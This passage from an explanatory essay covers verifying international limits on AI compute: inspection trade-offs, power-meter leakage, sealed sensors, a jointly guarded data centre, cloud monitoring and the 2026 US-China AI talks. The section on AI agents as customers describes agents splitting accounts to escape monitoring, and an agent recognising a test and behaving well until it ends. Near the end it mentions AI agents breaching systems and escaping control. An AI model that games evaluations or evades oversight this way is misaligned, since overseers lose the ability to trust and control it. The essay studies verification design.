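- **Security.** The inspections must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather attack, or build up its own arms, than keep the agreement. This sets a maximum for τ.

An agreement is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. The model expresses the security requirement as

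1 + δW(τ) + E ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

The right-hand side is the value of lasting peace. Each period of peace is worth 1 to the two states together, and δ discounts each later period. The 1 on the left is the period they have already settled. W(τ) is what the monitoring state could expect from a conflict, given what it has learned from inspections, and E is what the other state could expect from expelling the inspectors and then arming. If the two states could get more in total by abandoning the agreement than by keeping it, no division of the benefits will satisfy both. For example, if δ is 0.9 and E is 3.4, W can't exceed about 6.2. Inspections could then safely raise the monitoring state's prospects from 5 to 6, but not to 6.5.

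Coe and Vaynman also find that if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, an agreement would always be possible, however large the prize. This is compatible with the warning premise, under which a rival can't relax if a breakout would be too fast to respond to. The rival faces that breakout with or without an agreement, and an agreement can still save both sides money until it happens. Two operators might therefore accept monitoring that gives too little warning for either to relax completely.

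The trade-off can badly mislead a rival, as it did in Iraq's case. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the Special Security Office, which both concealed the weapons programmes and protected Saddam. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq would have had no reason to refuse inspections that didn't endanger the regime.

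### Compute and the "dead zone"

Some technologies make the trade-off worse than others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compared 24 military technologies on two measures. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. Jervis used the term for telling offence from defence. The second is integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when uses are hard to distinguish, and a close look exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement when the technology is widely integrated.

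| | Niche technology | Widely integrated technology |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | The best prospects for agreement. Example: long-range missiles since 1970. | Agreements limit what inspectors see or do without them. Example: warships. |
| **Hard to distinguish** | States accept close inspection of a narrow range of activities. Example: nuclear technology. | The "dead zone", where agreements almost always fail. Examples: cyber weapons, drones. |

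Satellites moved from the top left of the table to the bottom right. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 has no inspections because American officials thought they could already tell Soviet scientific satellites from weapons. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft able to dock with a satellite and repair it could also sabotage it, and armies and shipping companies both depended on satellites. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and in 1984 the Reagan administration warned that inspections could reveal too much about American space systems.

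Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone and describe the obstacles to controlling it as insurmountable. Their evidence doesn't test this directly, because AI isn't one of their 24 technologies and they excluded components such as microprocessors. They say most of the excluded technologies would also count as hard to distinguish and widely integrated, and that no agreement limits them. They don't treat this as support for their theory, because states had little to gain from limiting those technologies anyway.

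Compute fits the theory well on distinguishability, since an operator can change its use by loading different software. The fit is looser on integration. Drones are widespread, while a few companies own most AI chips and keep them in large buildings, much as states keep nuclear technology apart from other activities. But the work the chips do is widely integrated. A single cloud data centre may serve hospitals, banks and ministries at once. An inspector who reads its work could therefore learn secrets from across the economy, but would learn far fewer by measuring only its electricity use. So whether compute belongs in the dead zone depends partly on what the verifier measures.

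States can also make different uses of a technology easier to tell apart. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and space flights, and talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964 after it rejected inspections. By the early 1970s it kept its missiles in underground silos and launched larger, visibly different rockets into space, and the United States stopped asking for inspections. Operators could similarly separate their compute, for example by running inference at sites whose links are too slow for large training runs. Harack and colleagues also advise states not to put AI facilities beside sensitive equipment such as advanced military hardware, so that future inspections would expose less. Operators that separated their compute would lose some of the flexibility that makes it valuable, and inspectors still couldn't tell from the separation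 whether the inference was for attack or defence.

### What a power reading gives away

Even a meter on a building's power cable can reveal a developer's secrets. The cluster in the first section performs 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. If the meter shows a beat in the power draw every 1.2 seconds, each training step takes 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, parameters times tokens per step comes to 1.6 × 10¹⁸. A rival that guesses the developer uses 16 million tokens per step, a plausible figure for a large run, can work out that the model has 100 billion parameters. If the beat stops after 750,000 seconds, the rival can also infer that the developer trained on about 10 trillion tokens and may soon have a new model to release.

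This estimate depends on knowing how efficiently the chips ran and on guessing the batch size correctly. More detailed measurements reduce the guesswork. For instance, the performance counters described in the section on telemetry can be used to check a model's size while it answers questions. Security researchers have recovered the structure of neural networks from power and electromagnetic readings, and have used the size and timing of encrypted messages to infer what chatbots told users.

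The timing of its work may be the most dangerous thing for the port agent to reveal. If the port's accelerators become busy an hour after somebody publishes a new software flaw, the grid agent could infer that the port uses the affected software and hasn't finished repairing it. If the accelerators stay idle, the port may not have noticed the flaw.

### Ways to reveal less

The simplest remedy is a coarser sensor, but as the section on power readings explained, a meter that averages over a full second misses most training. A meter that takes two readings a second can detect training by its regular beat, but a rival with the same readings could use that beat to estimate the model's size.

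A better approach is to take detailed readings but limit what information leaves the sensor. The negotiators of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty solved a similar problem in the 1980s. The United States had first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised it couldn't accept them at its own factories. According to Coe and Vaynman, it later proposed a sensor at one missile factory that would show whether each missile leaving it was the banned type, without revealing the design of any permitted missile.

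A power meter could work the same way. Two 16-bit readings a second come to about 2.8 million bits a day. If a sealed device analysed the readings itself and sent the verifier only a yes or no every five minutes, the total would be 288 bits a day, almost 10,000 times less. One answer a day would reveal even less. But the verifier would then find it harder to notice a silent failure of the kind Kimpson found, and would depend more on positive controls.

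Both sides also have to trust the device. The verifier worries that the operator will tamper with it, and the operator worries that it secretly records more than it reports. Harack and colleagues think these worries are easier to resolve for a separate device than for an AI chip, because the device doesn't need the most advanced manufacturing. Rivals could make it together in an older factory or test it thoroughly. Harack and colleagues estimate that developers could design and install such devices in as little as several months, compared with several years for new security features on the chips.

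For questions that a sensor can't answer, Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both sides build, maintain and guard together, but whose contents neither can read. It would work as follows:

1. **Commit.** As the operator's chips work, the chips themselves or devices on the network produce cryptographic commitments to the code and data, like those used in zero-knowledge proofs.
2. **Deliver.** The operator later sends the code and data, encrypted, to the shared data centre.
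3. **Match.** The shared data centre checks that they match the commitments, so the operator can't substitute something innocent.
4. **Test.** It applies the agreed rules and any tests that the verifier has supplied. The verifier can keep some tests secret to stop the operator preparing for them.
5. **Report.** Only the results leave the building.

The port agent could use this arrangement to show whether it had scanned any of the grid's software, which is the question that matters most to the grid agent. The shared data centre would compare the files the port agent had scanned with a list of the grid's software, and report only whether any matched. Neither agent would see the other's files. But the test would have to ignore programs that both agents use, so the earlier problem of shared flaws would remain.

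A dishonest grid agent could also misuse the secret tests by submitting one that checks whether the port runs a program with a known flaw, rather than whether it runs the grid's software. A single yes would be enough to plan an attack. If the port agent could read every test first, it could refuse this one, but it could also prepare for the honest ones. Harack and colleagues suggest that each side review the other's code, and that researchers develop ways to show that a private test does what its author claims. They accept that such checks may never be perfect.

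The shared data centre would also hold both sides' most valuable secrets, so a single break-in could expose them all. Coe and Vaynman describe the same weakness in third-party inspectors, who are useful only if both sides believe they are impartial and free of either side's spies. The data centre replaces some of that trust with mathematics, but people still have to build and guard it. No such data centre exists yet, and Harack and colleagues list a realistic plan for one among the research still to do.

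*Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that verification can do harm even when it works, by slowing innovation or by concentrating information and power in whoever controls it. Its suggested safeguards include requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action and monitoring only large-scale work, which would spare most users but also leave out the port agent.

### States, regulators and cloud companies

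The trade-off is most severe between rival states because each might use what it learns against the other in a war. A government regulating its own companies, or a cloud company checking its customers, usually has less reason to want the other party defeated and more power to demand answers.

| | Rival states | Regulator and company | Cloud provider and customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who controls the chips** | The monitored state | The company or its cloud provider | The provider doing the monitoring |
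| **What the monitored party fears most** | Attack, sabotage or theft of its models | Leaks to competitors | Loss of privacy and trade secrets |
| **What can follow a refusal** | Its rival keeps arming | Fines or court orders, if the law provides for them | The provider withdraws its service |
| **Monitoring it might accept** | Jointly vetted devices with limited outputs | Records, inspections and supervised access to transcripts | Billing records and basic technical data |

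These categories can overlap. If an American regulator tried to inspect a Chinese company, the Chinese government would probably treat the regulator as a rival state's inspector.

Heim and colleagues describe four roles for cloud providers in regulating AI: protecting models from theft, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and restricting service for customers who break the rules. Airlines similarly check passengers' identities and turn some away, and banks keep records that help governments trace illegal money. A cloud provider already collects much of the information it would need for limited monitoring when it bills customers and maintains its machines, so this monitoring would reveal little more about customers than the provider already knows. But the provider can't check what data a customer trained on without access to the customer's code and data.

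Many of the largest cloud providers develop advanced AI themselves or have close ties to companies that do. A provider might be reluctant to report a partner, and a customer might not want a competitor watching its work. Heim and colleagues would apply the rules to a provider's own use of its chips as well as its customers' use. They also warn that the scheme needs support from many countries, because developers could otherwise move to places with weaker oversight. In January 2025, President Trump revoked their main example of governments beginning to adopt such a scheme, an American executive order that called for checks on foreign cloud customers.

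A customer can also stay below a reporting limit by using several providers. Suppose each provider reports anyone who rents more than 1,000 accelerators. A customer that rents 900 from each of ten providers has 9,000, and no provider reports it. Slow connections between the sites would make it harder to train one large model this way, but they would hardly affect agents searching for flaws, because each agent can work alone. To catch this customer, the providers could share their records, but they would have to recognise that all ten accounts belonged to the same customer, and they would learn a good deal about one another's business.

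### When the customer is an AI agent

Customers are harder to identify when they are AI agents. An agent might open many accounts, run a copy of itself in each, and rent chips for an hour at a time. Identity checks would still help if every account had to name a legally responsible person or company, but that party might know little about the agent's activity. Monthly bills would also arrive too late to reveal a one-hour attack while it was happening.

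The chips that the port agent rents may hold the agent itself, including its weights, instructions and record of past reasoning. A rival that obtained these could practise against a copy until it found an attack that worked, so close inspection could threaten the agent's survival even if it were innocent. The agent would be in a similar position to Saddam, who lived in the palaces where weapons might have been hidden.

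One advantage of renting for verification is that the port agent doesn't control the machines, so the grid agent could ask the cloud provider for evidence instead of relying on the port agent's word. If both agents used the same provider, it could act as a third-party monitor and tell each only whether the other was keeping to the agreed limits. But each agent would then depend on a company that could read its work, favour the other customer or switch it off.

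Unlike a state, an AI agent could also put a copy of itself in a shared data centre, where the grid agent could test how it behaves in thousands of simulated crises. The results would be evidence about its intentions, which records of past work can't provide. But a capable agent might recognise a test and behave well until it ended, and its owner could replace it the next day with an untested version. These points apply reasoning about states and cloud customers to AI agents, which may turn out to bargain quite differently.

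### What governments had agreed by December 2026

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that when states can't verify limits on a technology, they should try to manage behaviour instead. States could agree on which actions are unacceptable and watch for the effects of those actions. This monitoring is much less intrusive than checking what each side possesses, but it lets a state respond only after the damage is done.

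The United States and China have begun with something close to this. After President Trump hosted Xi Jinping in September 2026, the two governments announced regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the United States calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official announcements, which are nearly identical except that the Chinese one calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". In the quoted passages, neither government promises to limit its compute or to let the other check how it uses that compute.

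According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the agreement, the White House gave no starting date for the US-China incident channel and didn't specify which incidents would count or what information each side would share. In November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said work on the dialogue had begun. The Russian state outlet Sputnik, in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), quoted him as expecting the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Such exchanges could help them agree on which models are dangerous but wouldn't show either country how the other was using its chips.

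The experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the two countries to set up a system for reporting incidents, not to reach a comprehensive agreement on AI. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. This has become a practical concern since the attack on Hugging Face and Australia's statement that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Triolo pointed out that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, because it can't pass on warnings it hasn't received. A hotline between governments would not have shortened the week that OpenAI took to discover July's attack.

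Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, thought the summit's modest results might be close to the most that US–China relations allowed. He noted that the United States leads in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Reporting an incident also involves a small version of the transparency–security trade-off, because a government that admits its AI agents have escaped control reveals something about what they can do and how well it guards them. Triolo expected the channel to last only if the two governments could protect the sensitive information passed through it.
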